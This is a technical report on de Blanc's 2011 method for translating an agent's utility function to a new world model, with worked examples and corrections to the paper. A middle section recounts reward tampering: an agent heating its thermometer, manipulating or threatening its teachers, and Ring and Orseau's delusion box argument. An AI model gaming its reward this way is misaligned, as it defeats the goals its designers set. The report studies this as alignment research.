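# De Blanc's 2011 method for carrying a utility function from an old world model to a new one

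## What problem was de Blanc trying to solve?

Peter de Blanc's short paper *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, published in May 2011, considers an artificial agent that replaces its model of the world with a better one. The agent's programmers wrote its goal in terms of the old model, so the goal may have no clear meaning in the new one. De Blanc proposed a mathematical procedure for carrying the goal over to the new model. He was then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit that studied how people might give safe goals to very capable AI systems and later renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Writers in that field now call the wider problem *ontology identification*.

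An undated biography on the Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board* page describes de Blanc as a young Philadelphian with a mathematics degree from Temple University. He came across the Singularity Institute's work in 2003 and was about to join it in developing a theory of goal systems for self-improving programs. His earlier paper, *Convergence of expected utility for universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009), showed that for a very general kind of agent, an unbounded utility function leaves the expected utility of every policy undefined. The proof needs several assumptions, one of which he admitted might not be so plausible.

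In his 2011 paper, de Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says that it is intractable for large models. The 2015 essay *What's a good ontology?* calls the paper "a preliminary attempt", which seems fair. De Blanc thanks Roko Mijic, with whom he discussed ontological crises in 2009, and Steve Rayhawk, who criticised the work.

### How a goal loses its meaning

De Blanc's agent has a model of its surroundings, which he calls an ontology. It consists of the states the world can be in and the rules for moving between them. The agent also has a utility function, which gives each state a number for how desirable it is. For each action it could take, the agent multiplies the utility of every state that might follow by the probability of that state, then adds up the products. It picks the action with the largest total.

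A hypothetical heating controller has a world model with two states, Cold with utility 0 and Warm with utility 1. When the room is cold, heating leads to Warm with probability 0.9, so its expected utility is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. Doing nothing leads to Warm with probability 0.2, so its expected utility is 0.2, and the controller heats.

Now suppose the controller gets a new model with states A, B and C, perhaps one that predicts the room far better. The new model gives a probability for each of its three states, but the utility function has entries only for Cold and Warm, so the controller has no utilities to multiply those probabilities by. State A's utility is undefined, not low or zero. This is an ontological crisis, which occurs when an agent's goal refers to the states of a model it no longer uses. Until something resolves the crisis, the agent cannot compare plans.

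De Blanc gives the example of an agent that uses classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a particular temperature. This goal is easy to define in classical terms, because temperature depends on how fast the atoms in the region are moving, and each classical state lists the position and velocity of every atom. When the agent adopts quantum physics, it can no longer apply that definition, because a quantum state does not give each atom a definite position and velocity.

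Quantum physics has its own concept of temperature, but a physicist who matches it to the classical one has already done the translation. The agent's utility function calculates temperature from the motions of classical atoms, and nothing in it specifies which quantum quantity should replace those motions. De Blanc wanted a systematic procedure that an agent could use to find the replacement without a physicist's help.

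Programmers who write a utility function by hand have to decide how good each state of a model is. They can do this only for a model they understand, which usually means one they designed. If the agent learns a model from experience, that model might be much more accurate, but the programmers might not be able to tell which of its states to prefer. However, an agent that can never leave its first model will not be very powerful. De Blanc therefore considers an agent that starts with a model its programmers understand, has its goal defined in that model, and later replaces the model.

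Not every agent faces this problem. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), submitted a few months after de Blanc's paper, the University of Wisconsin computer scientist Bill Hibbard separates environments by how much the designer knows in advance. Chess is fully known, so its programmers can write in the correct model and the goal from the first step. Designers who know nothing about an environment cannot write a goal about its contents. The physical world lies between these cases. People know enough about it to say roughly what they want, but too little to write down a final model, so an ontological crisis can be expected.

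### The escape through percepts

De Blanc first considers a way to avoid the problem. A programmer can define utility on the agent's percepts (the inputs from its sensors) rather than on the states of its model. The set of possible sensor readings stays the same however often the agent revises its physics.

AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal but uncomputable agent, works this way. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) splits each input into an ordinary observation and a numerical reward. The agent maximises its expected total reward. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its environment and updates its confidence in each as evidence comes in, but its goal stays the same because a reward of 1 counts the same under every hypothesis.

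De Blanc finds the approach unsatisfactory because people who build an agent care about the changes it makes in the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes. If the heating controller's reward comes from a thermometer, warming the thermometer with a match produces as much reward as warming the room. He would rather put what the builders care about directly into the utility function than leave it to an outside system that the agent might manipulate.

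Hutter had seen part of this danger. He wrote that sufficiently intelligent agents might raise their rewards by manipulating or threatening their human teachers. Where there are no humans to manipulate and the reward serves the agent's survival, he thought AIXI might tamper with its own reward feedback, but would probably resist because tampering is unlikely to help it survive in the long run. That reassurance depends on a link between reward and survival that the thermometer in the heating example lacks.

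Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau made the worry more precise in 2011 with an imaginary device, the delusion box, which lets an agent rewrite its own observations. As Hibbard recounts their argument, rewards lie between 0 and 1. If the box exists, an agent that uses it gets a reward of 1 every time, so the value of using it is at least P, the agent's probability that it exists. Suppose, for example, that honest work would earn 0.8 on average in a world with the box. The value of leaving the box alone is then at most 0.8 × P + (1 − P), so the agent prefers the box once P exceeds about 0.83. Exploration can bring P arbitrarily close to 1. Hibbard notes that these arguments are not complete proofs, even though Ring and Orseau wrote them in formal language, but the logic is hard to fault for an agent that values only its input.

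Hibbard's remedy, like de Blanc's, is to make utility depend on the agent's model of the world. He gives the example of his dogs, who are out of sight while he writes. He is confident that they are resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy, and he cares about their happiness as his mental model represents it, whatever his senses report at that moment. But an artificial agent has to learn its model, so the designer must at first describe the valued things by specifications, such as texts or images, and hope that these match something in the model the agent learns. Hibbard concedes that they may match nothing, in which case the agent fails or keeps searching.

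A goal about percepts always has a value, but it can measure the wrong thing. De Blanc instead starts with goals about the world, which can be about the right thing, and tries to repair them when a change of model makes them stop applying.

### De Blanc's answer in outline

De Blanc uses models with a finite set of hidden states. Each model gives the probability of moving from one state to another after each action, and the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The old and new models may have no states in common, but they describe the same agent, so they share its actions and possible sensor readings. De Blanc's method looks for two mappings, one from new states to old and one from old states to new, that let each model best reproduce the other's predictions. Either mapping can match one state to several, each with some probability. The method then gives each new state the expected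 utility of the old states it maps to. For example, if Warm has utility 1 and Cold has utility 0, a new state that maps to Warm with probability 0.7 and to Cold with probability 0.3 gets a utility of 0.7. Sensor readings help to align the two models, but the goal is still about states.

### When two models match

The easiest way to see what it means for one model to reproduce another's predictions is to start with a perfect match and then loosen it. The examples below were made up for this report. They use the same heating controller, with heating as its only action. In the old model, heating turns Cold into Warm with probability 0.9 and leaves it Cold with probability 0.1, while Warm always stays Warm. The sensor reads "low" in Cold and "high" in Warm.

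The strictest match is an isomorphism, a one-to-one relabelling of states that makes two models identical. Suppose the new model has states X and Y. Heating turns Y into X with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves it at Y, X always stays X, and the sensor reads "low" in Y and "high" in X. If we relabel Y as Cold and X as Warm, the new model matches the old one exactly. The opposite relabelling fails, because X never changes and Cold usually does when heated. There is then little doubt about how to translate the goal, with X getting utility 1 and Y getting 0.

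An isomorphism requires both models to have the same number of states, which will seldom be true of an old model and a better one. Bisimulation does not require this. It is a relation that pairs states if they give the same outputs and, under every action, lead with equal probability to paired states. According to *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023), Robin Milner and David Park introduced bisimulation in the theory of concurrent computation in 1980 and 1981, and a version for probabilistic transitions followed in 1991. The definition compares states within one system, but it can be applied to two models by putting all their states into a single set.

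Suppose the new model distinguishes two kinds of warm room, and the sensor reads "high" in both. The table gives the probability of each next state when the room is heated.

| Next state | From Cold | From Warm-1 | From Warm-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Warm-1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Warm-2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The old Cold is paired with the new Cold, and the old Warm with both Warm-1 and Warm-2. From the new Cold, the chance of reaching a warm state is 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9, as in the old model. From either warm state, the chance of staying warm is 1, also as in the old model. This pairing is therefore a bisimulation, even though three states cannot match two one-to-one. *Bisimulation Metrics are Optimal Transport Distances, and Can be Computed Efficiently* (2024) explains that bisimilar starting points produce the same distribution over whole sequences of labels, which here are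 sensor readings, so an observer who saw only the sensor could never tell paired states apart.

The weakness of bisimulation is that it requires an exact match, so a small change to one model can remove every pairing. For example, one column of the table could change slightly, so that Warm-2 turns Cold with probability 0.001 and stays Warm-2 with probability 0.799. Warm-2 could then no longer pair with the old Warm, which never turns Cold. Warm-1 would lose its pairing too, since half the time it leads to Warm-2. The new Cold leads to both of them, so it would also lose its pairing, leaving no old state with a partner.

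Researchers on planning under uncertainty had run into the same difficulty. Ferns, Castro and colleagues (2012), in *Methods for Computing State Similarity in Markov Decision Processes*, call any exact equivalence too unstable for this reason. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2012) calls for a measure of "how bisimilar" two states are. Ferns and colleagues favour distances that are zero exactly when two states are bisimilar and that vary continuously with the probabilities, so a tiny change in the probabilities changes the distance only slightly.

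De Blanc instead uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution predicts outcomes drawn from another. Suppose a sensor reads "high" or "low" with probability 0.5 each, but a model predicts probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. For each reading, we divide the true probability by the predicted one, take the natural logarithm, and multiply by the true probability. The sum is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. A perfect prediction scores 0.

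The divergence is not symmetric. If the true probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 and the model predicts 0.5 for each reading, the divergence is about 0.37. It is infinite whenever the predicting distribution gives probability zero to something that can occur.

The leaking room shows how much the direction can matter. The figures below are only for whether the room is warm or cold after one step of heating. Using Warm-2, which includes the leak, to predict the old Warm gives a divergence of only about 0.001 nats. Using the old Warm to predict Warm-2 gives an infinite divergence, because the old model rules out a cold room, while the new model gives it a probability of one in a thousand.

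## How does the method choose a mapping between two models?

De Blanc finds his two mappings by search. A program scores each candidate pair by how badly the models reproduce each other's predictions, and keeps the pair with the lowest score. The method uses utilities only after the search, so two agents with the same pair of models and opposite goals could use the same mappings.

The heater and lamp examples in this section, and the calculations throughout it, are this report's own.

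### The models as matrices

De Blanc calls an ontology with finitely many hidden states a finite state model. At each step, the model changes state and then produces a sensor reading that depends only on the new state. He calls the set of possible actions the motor alphabet and the set of possible readings the sensor alphabet. The agent's body fixes both alphabets, so the old model O₀ and the new model O₁ share them. These shared alphabets are initially the only connection between the two models' states.

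A model with n states, m actions and s possible readings consists of m transition matrices of size n×n and one output matrix of size s×n. The transition matrix for action x is Tˣ, where the superscript is a label and not a power. Each column of Tˣ lists the probabilities of the next state given one present state. Each column of the output matrix A lists the probabilities of the readings in one state. Subscripts identify the model, so T₀ˣ and A₀ belong to the old model.

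The heating controller has one action, so each of its models has one transition matrix. In the old model, the column for Cold is (0.1, 0.9) and the column for Warm is (0, 1). The new model has two kinds of warm room, and its transition matrix is the 3×3 table shown earlier. Its output matrix has two rows, for "low" and "high", and three columns, one for each state.

### Reading the old utilities through φ

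The mapping φ runs from new states to old ones so that the agent can give each new state a utility by looking up the corresponding old state. A mapping from old to new could send two old states with utilities 0 and 1 to the same new state, giving it conflicting values. It could also leave a new state with no value if no old state mapped to it.

De Blanc makes φ a chance mapping, which gives each new state a probability distribution over old states, so a new state that falls between two old ones can be matched partly to each. An ordinary function would have to match it to exactly one. If the old model has n₀ states and the new one n₁, φ is an n₀×n₁ matrix with one column for each new state.

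De Blanc writes the new utility function as U∘φ, meaning "apply φ, then U". Taken literally this does not work, because U needs a single state and φ produces a distribution. Colthurst (2013), in a blog post on the paper, treated φ as an ordinary function that returns one old state. A reply under the post objected that φ is a chance mapping, so that the new utility can only be an average:

U₁(j) = Σᵢ φᵢⱼ U(i)

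Here φᵢⱼ is the probability that new state j maps to old state i, and the sum runs over all the old states.

"Can only be" is a little too strong, because a very cautious designer could give each new state the lowest utility among the old states it might map to. But averaging has an advantage for an agent that maximises expected utility, because a plan always gets the same expected utility whether the agent calculates it from the new states or first translates the plan's results into old states. Suppose new state A maps to Warm for certain and gets a utility of 1, while B, the state from the earlier example, maps to Warm with probability 0.7 and otherwise to Cold, and gets 0.7. A plan that leads to A or B with equal probability has an expected utility of 0.85. If the agent first translates the results into old states, the plan leads to Warm with probability 0.5 + 0.35 = 0.85, so its expected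 utility is again 0.85. Under the cautious rule, B would get 0, so the first calculation would give 0.5 and the second would still give 0.85.

### What the mapping should be like

De Blanc sets three requirements for φ. The first is that φ should depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the labels of their states. For example, φ should not match a new state with the old state "Warm" just because a programmer named the new one "Warm" too.

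He also requires φ to be an isomorphism whenever the two models are isomorphic. He treats this as a special case of his third requirement, that φ should nearly be an isomorphism whenever the models are nearly isomorphic. He admits that the exact case may look irrelevant, since an agent has no need to replace a model with an exact copy. But he argues that the third requirement matters in practice because both models describe the same reality, so they should resemble that reality and therefore each other.

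The argument is reasonable for a modest revision but weaker for a drastic one, such as the change from classical to quantum physics. Both theories describe the same world and predict everyday events well, but their states have very different structures. The word "nearly" also appears twice in the third requirement without a definition. De Blanc defines it indirectly by scoring how close each mapping is to an isomorphism and looking for the mapping with the best score.

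An isomorphism can be reversed, so de Blanc adds a second probabilistic mapping, an n₁×n₀ matrix from old states to new ones. He "fancifully" calls it φ⁻¹, since it may not be a true inverse. If φ sends both Warm-1 and Warm-2 to Warm, no mapping can recover the original state with certainty, so φ⁻¹ has to divide Warm's probability between them in some proportion.

### The score, term by term

To predict the new model's dynamics through the old model, the method uses φ to translate a new state into old states, applies the old model's transition matrix for some action x, and translates the result back with φ⁻¹. In matrix form this is φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ, read from right to left. Baez and Fritz (2014) explain in *A Bayesian Characterization of Relative Entropy* that chaining probabilistic mappings means multiplying their matrices, and that the product's columns are again probability distributions. So φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ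 is an n₁×n₁ matrix of predictions, the same size as T₁ˣ. The method computes the KL divergence between each pair of corresponding columns and adds up the results.

For the two kinds of warm room, let φ send the new Cold to Cold and both warm states to Warm, and let the return map send Cold to Cold and divide Warm equally between Warm-1 and Warm-2. From the new Cold, the old model predicts Cold with probability 0.1 and Warm with 0.9, which translates back to 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45 for the three new states. The new model gives 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, so the divergence is about 0.05 nats. From either warm state, the translated prediction is split equally between Warm-1 and Warm-2. This matches the new model's prediction from Warm-1, so the divergence there is zero. From Warm-2 the new model gives 0.2 and 0.8, for a divergence of about 0.19. The total is about 0.24.

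Sending Warm to Warm-1 with probability 0.45 instead of 0.5 lowers the total to about 0.23, and with this φ no other division does better. The total cannot reach zero because the old model has only one Warm state and so makes the same predictions from Warm-1 and Warm-2, while the new model's predictions differ. This is a little surprising, because the pairing is an exact bisimulation and de Blanc describes his criterion as a combination of bisimulation and KL divergence. But bisimulation only requires the old model to give the right probability that the next state is warm, while de Blanc's score also penalises errors in how that probability is split between the two warm states.

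The method then does the same in the other direction, using the new model to reproduce the old one's dynamics. It compares T₀ˣ with φT₁ˣφ⁻¹. In the heating example the match is perfect, because the old model does not distinguish between kinds of warm room. This term stops the translation from dropping part of the old model. If some old state can follow from an action, and no new state maps to it, then φT₁ˣφ⁻¹ assigns it zero probability and the divergence is infinite. So if the agent's goal was to be in a certain old state, and that state was reachable in the old model, at least one new state has to map to it with nonzero probability.

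The dynamics alone may not determine which new state corresponds to which old one. Suppose an agent has a lamp with a single button, and its old model has the states On and Off, which swap whenever the agent presses the button. Its new model has states P and Q, which also swap. Matching P with On fits the dynamics perfectly, and so does matching P with Off. If the agent also has a light sensor that reads "light" in On and P, and "dark" in Off and Q, only the first matching fits the sensor.

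This is the job of the two sensor terms. A₀φ gives the readings that the old model predicts for each new state, and it should be close to A₁. In the same way, A₁φ⁻¹ gives the new model's predictions for each old state and should be close to A₀. The quantity to minimise is then

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

where D(P ‖ Q) stands for the sum of the KL divergences of the columns, with P as the true distribution and Q as the approximation.

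The formula printed in the paper is different and contains a mistake. It compares A₁ with φ⁻¹A₀φ, and A₀ with φA₁φ⁻¹. The matrix A₀φ has s rows and φ⁻¹ has n₀ columns, so φ⁻¹ can multiply A₀φ only if the old model has exactly as many states as there are sensor readings. The paper's only example has an old model with four states and a sensor with three readings, so the product is undefined. Multiplying A₀φ by φ⁻¹ is also unnecessary, because both models use the same sensor readings and the old model's predictions don't need to be translated back.

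De Blanc's text just before the formula gives the version that works, with A₀φ close to A₁ and A₁φ⁻¹ close to A₀. He most likely copied the pattern of the dynamics terms by accident. His program produced results for the four-state example, so it cannot have used the formula as printed.

### What the score counts

With m actions, there are (m + 1) × (n₀ + n₁) columns to compare. The score weights them all equally, so a state the agent visits once counts as much as one it visits every day.

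Other methods for comparing models of different sizes usually weight the states. *Information-Theoretic Reduction of Markov Chains* (Geiger, 2022) surveys ways of replacing a large Markov chain (a model with chance transitions but no choice of action) with a smaller one. One approach groups the large chain's states into clusters and "lifts" the small chain back to the full set of states, so that the two can be compared using the KL divergence. The lifting serves the same purpose as de Blanc's return map, but a formula determines it once the clusters are known. In one version, the formula divides each cluster's probability among its states according to how often the large chain visits them. The divergence also weights each state by its long-run share of visits.

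Weighting states by visits changes the return map. If the controller keeps heating, the room eventually spends 2/7 of its time in Warm-1, 5/7 in Warm-2 and none in Cold. The best return map under this weighting sends Warm to Warm-1 with probability 2/7, or about 0.29. The unweighted score gives 0.45, partly because it counts the new Cold as much as the warm states, even though the room soon leaves Cold for good. In this example φ is the same either way, so the utilities do not change, but in other cases they could.

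De Blanc's method weights all states equally, though he does not discuss weights. One can defend this choice because his models include actions. How often an agent visits a state depends on its actions, which depend on the new utilities that the method is meant to produce. Equal weights avoid this circularity, but they let rare states influence the mapping as much as common ones.

### Why the divergence runs in this direction

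De Blanc treats the matrices of the two models as the true distributions and anything that depends on φ or φ⁻¹ as an approximation. A translated prediction therefore gets an infinite penalty for giving zero probability to an outcome that the model it approximates allows, but only a finite penalty for giving some probability to an outcome that the model rules out.

This is why the return map has to spread an old state's probability over several new states when the new model has extra states. Suppose it sent Warm entirely to Warm-1. The old model's translated predictions would then give Warm-2 zero probability, while the new model gives it 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8 depending on the starting state, so the score would be infinite. More generally, every new state that can follow from some action must receive some probability from at least one old state. If there are more such new states than old states,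 at least one old state has to cover several. The same holds for φ when the new model has fewer states.

Reversing the divergence would make the method fail on de Blanc's own test, in which an agent learns that its corridor has five squares, not four. Every move in the corridor has one certain result, so any prediction that gave some probability to another square would score infinity. The translated predictions would therefore have to be exactly right. They cannot all be, because a step to the left can end on four different squares in the longer corridor but only three in the shorter one, and each of those three can stand for only one new square if the prediction has to be certain. Every candidate mapping would score infinity, and the program could not choose between them.

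The direction he chose has a similar weakness when the old model rules out a reading that the new model allows. Suppose the controller's thermometer can also read "error", and the old model gives this reading zero probability in every state. If the new model gives it a probability of one in a million in even one state, A₀φ still gives it zero for every φ, so every candidate again scores infinity. A programmer could avoid this by giving every reading a tiny probability in the old model, but de Blanc does not mention the problem.

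### Is the choice of KL divergence justified?

One reader who discussed the paper online in 2011 agreed with looking for isomorphisms but thought much of the rest was unmotivated, including the choice of KL divergence. The reader pointed out that KL divergence is not symmetric and wondered whether an agent using it would show "non-monotonic behavior" when it changed models.

The asymmetry of each divergence is easier to defend than the choice of divergence as the measure, because the whole score is symmetric between the two models. Swapping O₀ with O₁ and φ with φ⁻¹ only reorders the score's four terms. An agent going from the new model back to the old one would therefore face the same search and could use the same pair of mappings with their roles reversed. The remaining asymmetry is sensible, since it is between a model's own predictions and translated imitations of them.

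This does not guarantee that the agent's goal would survive a round trip to the new model and back. After the round trip, each old state has the average utility of the old states it reaches through φ⁻¹ and then φ. In the heating example, Cold comes back to Cold and Warm to Warm, so the utilities are unchanged. If the two mappings blur states together, the utilities will usually shift, and the score does not prevent that. A symmetric measure would not prevent it either, because the shift comes from the blurring.

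De Blanc gives no argument for choosing this measure beyond saying which distributions count as true. A partial justification appeared three years later. Baez and Fritz consider a measurement that merges the states of a system, together with a hypothesis about how likely each state is, given the result. This is close to a φ that merges Warm-1 and Warm-2 and a φ⁻¹ that divides Warm between them. They prove that the KL divergence is the only measure of how far the hypothesis is from the system's true probabilities, up to a constant multiple, that meets four conditions. It must be zero when the hypothesis gives the true probabilities, and it must meet a mild continuity condition. When one measurement follows another, the value for the whole process must be the sum of their two values. If a coin decides which of two measurements to make, the value must be the average of their two values, weighted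 by the coin's probabilities.

The last condition is the most distinctive. Suppose the true probabilities of Cold, Warm-1 and Warm-2 are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. One measurement merges the two warm states, and the hypothesis splits their combined probability equally between them. The relative entropy between the true probabilities and this guess is 0.051 nats. A second measurement merges Cold and Warm into one state, and the hypothesis gives each a probability of 0.5, for a relative entropy of 0.368 nats. Together, the two steps assign probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 to the three original states, and the relative entropy is 0.419 nats, the sum of the other two.

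The theorem does not fully cover de Blanc's case. Baez and Fritz require the measurement to send each state to exactly one result, while φ can divide a state among several. They also compare probabilities of states at one moment, not tables of transitions. Their result makes the KL divergence a natural choice but does not show that this method needs it.

De Blanc could also have used the Kantorovich metric, with which Ferns and colleagues had measured approximate bisimulation before 2011. To turn one distribution into another, probability has to be moved between states. The metric multiplies each amount moved by the distance it moves, and takes the smallest possible total. It is symmetric, and it stays finite as long as the distances between states do. For the leaking room, only a thousandth of the probability has to move, so the total is a thousandth of the distance between Warm and Cold.

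However, the metric needs those distances first. Ferns and colleagues calculate them iteratively from differences in immediate reward and in where each action leads. De Blanc's agent has no utilities for its new states, so he would have had to start from something else, such as differences in sensor readings. That seems possible, and it would have removed the infinities. The KL divergence is simpler to apply because it needs no distances between states, but the reader was right that De Blanc should have explained why he used it.

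### Searching for the best pair

No formula gives the best φ and φ⁻¹ directly, so De Blanc used hill-climbing. The search starts from random mappings, makes a small change, keeps it if the score improves, and repeats until no small change helps. A lower score is better. Random starting mappings normally give every match some probability, so the search can start from a finite score unless either model rules out a sensor reading altogether.

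Hill-climbing can stop at a local optimum, a pair of mappings that is better than any similar pair but worse than some very different one. Suppose the lamp agent's light sensor is right only 60 per cent of the time in both models. Matching P with On and Q with Off still scores 0. The reversed matching fits the dynamics perfectly but gets the sensor slightly wrong, and scores about 0.32. Halfway between them, where every match has a probability of 0.5, the score is about 2.85. A search that starts close to the reversed matching will stop there, because every small step away makes the score worse. If the agent's original goal was to have the lamp on, its new goal would be to have the lamp off.

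These traps arise because the score depends on φ and φ⁻¹ multiplied together. With either mapping fixed, the score is a convex function of the other, so any local optimum is also the best overall. A program could therefore improve the two mappings in turn, but it could still get stuck at the reversed lamp, where neither mapping can improve unless the other changes too.

The usual remedy for local optima is to start the search from many different places and keep the best result. De Blanc's program found several local optima in the corridor, and he reports the best of 10 runs. Ten runs are probably plenty for the lamp, which has only two sensible matchings. But the program may not have found the best pair of mappings for the corridor, where the two mappings together contain 31 probabilities that can vary freely.

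## What did the corridor test show?

De Blanc writes in his abstract that he points to some possible approaches and evaluates them on his examples, but he reports only one test of one approach. In that test, an agent learns that its corridor is longer than it thought, and the method gives the answer de Blanc expected. However, the test is easy because the agent's sensors can detect the place it wants to reach.

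The paper prints the two models and the best mappings the program found, but not their score. The scores and variations below were calculated for this report using the corrected formula.

### The corridor

The agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and if it tries to move past either end, it stays where it is. Its sensor has three readings, for the left end, the right end and anywhere in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so the fourth square has a utility of 1 and the others have 0.

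The agent then learns that the corridor has five squares. The actions and the sensor stay the same. In both models, each move has one certain result and each square has one fixed sensor reading. Numbering from the left, squares 2 and 3 of the old corridor give the same reading, as do squares 2, 3 and 4 of the new one.

Before giving his result, De Blanc says the most plausible answer is that the agent should stand at the right end of the longer corridor. He would also accept the square one step short of it, where the agent used to think the corridor ended, though he calls this "stretching plausibility a bit". Any other answer would seem wrong to him.

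### The mappings the program found

De Blanc prints the best result of the program's 10 runs. This is φ, which maps new squares to old ones:

| Old square | From new 1 | From new 2 | From new 3 | From new 4 | From new 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The ends of the new corridor match the ends of the old one, and the squares next to the ends match too. The new middle square has no counterpart, so φ divides it almost equally between the two inner squares of the old corridor. The return map φ⁻¹ is less tidy:

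| New square | From old 1 | From old 2 | From old 3 | From old 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.715 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.270 | 0.283 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.715 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Some columns add up to 0.999 because of rounding. Each inner square of the old corridor goes mostly to the new square at the same distance from the nearer end, and most of the rest goes to the new middle square.

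The agent translates the goal by looking up how much of each new square φ sends to old square 4. φ sends all of new square 5 there and none of the others, so the new utilities are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1. The agent should therefore stand at the right end, as de Blanc had hoped.

### Following one square through the old model

The translated utilities are exactly right, but the translated predictions are much less accurate. If the agent is in the new middle square and moves left, the new model predicts that it will end up in new square 2.

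To make the same prediction through the old model, φ first translates the middle square into old square 2 with probability 0.503 and old square 3 with probability 0.496. Moving left takes these to old squares 1 and 2. The return map then sends old square 1 to new square 1, and divides old square 2 among new squares 1, 2 and 3. The final probabilities are:

- new square 1: 0.503 + 0.496 × 0.014 ≈ 0.510
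- new square 2: 0.496 × 0.715 ≈ 0.355
- new square 3: 0.496 × 0.270 ≈ 0.134

The correct square gets a probability of only 0.355, and the most likely result is that the agent jumps two squares to the left end. This happens because the method uses a four-square corridor to imitate a five-square one, so somewhere a single step in the old corridor has to cover more than a single step in the new one.

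The example also shows why φ divides the middle square. If φ sent it entirely to old square 2, a move to the left would always lead to old square 1 and then to new square 1. The correct square would then get zero probability, which would make the score infinite. The same would happen with a move to the right if φ sent the middle square entirely to old square 3.

### Scoring the printed answer

Each move has one certain result, so its KL divergence is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the translated prediction gives to that result. For the move just described, it is −ln 0.355, or about 1.04 nats. The table gives the probability of the correct result for all ten moves in the new corridor.

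| Starting square | Move left | Move right |
|---|---|---|
| New 1 | 1 | 0.715 |
| New 2 | 1 | 0.283 |
| New 3 | 0.355 | 0.360 |
| New 4 | 0.270 | 1 |
| New 5 | 0.715 | 1 |

Together these moves contribute about 5.30 nats. In the other direction, the new model predicts four of the eight moves in the old corridor correctly with certainty. It gives the correct result of each of the other four a probability between 0.62 and 0.73, which adds 1.56 nats. The sensor readings add about 0.02, bringing the total to about 6.88 nats.

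For comparison, a pair of mappings that sent every square to all squares with equal probability would score about 36.3, so the program had found most of the structure the two corridors share, though not the best pair of mappings.

A slightly different pair does better. Let φ divide the new middle square exactly in half and otherwise leave it as printed. Let φ⁻¹ send each inner square of the old corridor to the nearer of its two new squares with probability a, and to the middle square with probability 1 − a. This pair is symmetric, so it looks the same if we swap left and right throughout. Its score is

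2 × [ln 2 − 3 ln a − ln(1 − a) − ln(1 − a/2)]

The score is lowest where 5a² − 12a + 6 = 0, which gives a ≈ 0.71 and a score of about 6.79. That is 0.09 lower than the printed pair's score. Rounding in the printed figures can account for less than 0.02 of the difference.

Most of the difference comes from the 0.014 probability with which the printed φ⁻¹ sends old square 2 to the left end of the new corridor. This serves little purpose, since the sensor gives different readings in those two squares. Moving the 0.014 to the middle square, and changing nothing else, lowers the score from 6.88 to about 6.82.

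A hill-climbing program that kept going until no small change helped would have made this improvement. The paper does not say when de Blanc's program stopped. It may have stopped after a fixed number of steps, or it may have used a slightly different score from the one he describes. He misprinted the formula's sensor terms, but leaving them out would not explain the result, because the same change would still lower the score.

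The error does not change the agent's goal. The symmetric pair has almost the same φ as the printed pair and gives the new squares the same utilities. But the error does mean that the printed matrices only approximate the minimum of the criterion.

### Do the mappings undo each other?

De Blanc observes that φφ⁻¹ and φ⁻¹φ are both close to an identity matrix, which leaves every state unchanged. He concludes that an agent can translate from one model to the other and nearly recover the information it started with. This is true if the agent starts with the old model, but much less so if it starts with the new one.

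The product φφ⁻¹ maps each old square to the new corridor and back. According to the paper, squares 1 to 4 return to themselves with probabilities of 1, 0.851, 0.856 and 1, so the product is fairly close to an identity matrix.

This matrix gives a probability of 0.137 that old square 3 comes back as old square 1, which is almost certainly a misprint. With that entry, the column adds up to 1.136 instead of 1. Multiplying the printed φ and φ⁻¹ gives 0.001, which makes the column add up correctly. The mistake would matter to anyone who used the matrix to carry a goal from the old model to the new one and back. If the goal were to stand at the left end, old square 3 would return with a utility of 0.137 and old square 2 with 0.014, although square 2 is nearer to the left end.

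The other product, φ⁻¹φ, takes a new square to the old corridor and back. Squares 1 to 5 return to themselves with probabilities of 1, 0.715, 0.276, 0.715 and 1. Square 3 is more likely to come back as square 2 (0.360) or square 4 (0.355) than as itself.

No choice of mappings could make φ⁻¹φ very close to an identity matrix. A matrix's trace is the sum of the entries on its main diagonal, which here are the probabilities that each square returns to itself. The trace of a product of two matrices does not depend on the order of multiplication, so φφ⁻¹ and φ⁻¹φ have the same trace. The matrix φφ⁻¹ has only four diagonal entries, each at most 1, so that trace cannot exceed 4, while a 5×5 identity matrix has a trace of 5. The printed φ⁻¹φ has a trace of about 3.71, so a new square returns to itself with an average probability of 0.74, and the highest average that any mappings could achieve is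 0.8.

This loss is unavoidable when the new model has more states than the old one, as it often will when an agent improves its model. The loss need not harm the goal, because the agent gets its utilities through φ alone and does not have to map back.

### How much do the sensors help?

The test was easy to pass because the agent's goal was to stand at the right end of the corridor, and its sensor had a reading that occurred only there.

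The translated utility of a new square is the probability that φ sends it to old square 4, the only old square where the sensor reads "right end". So each new square's utility equals the probability of a "right end" reading that the old model predicts for it. The score compares this prediction with the new model, in which the reading is certain in square 5 and impossible everywhere else. The penalty for wrong readings in the new corridor is therefore zero only if the utilities of the five squares are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1.

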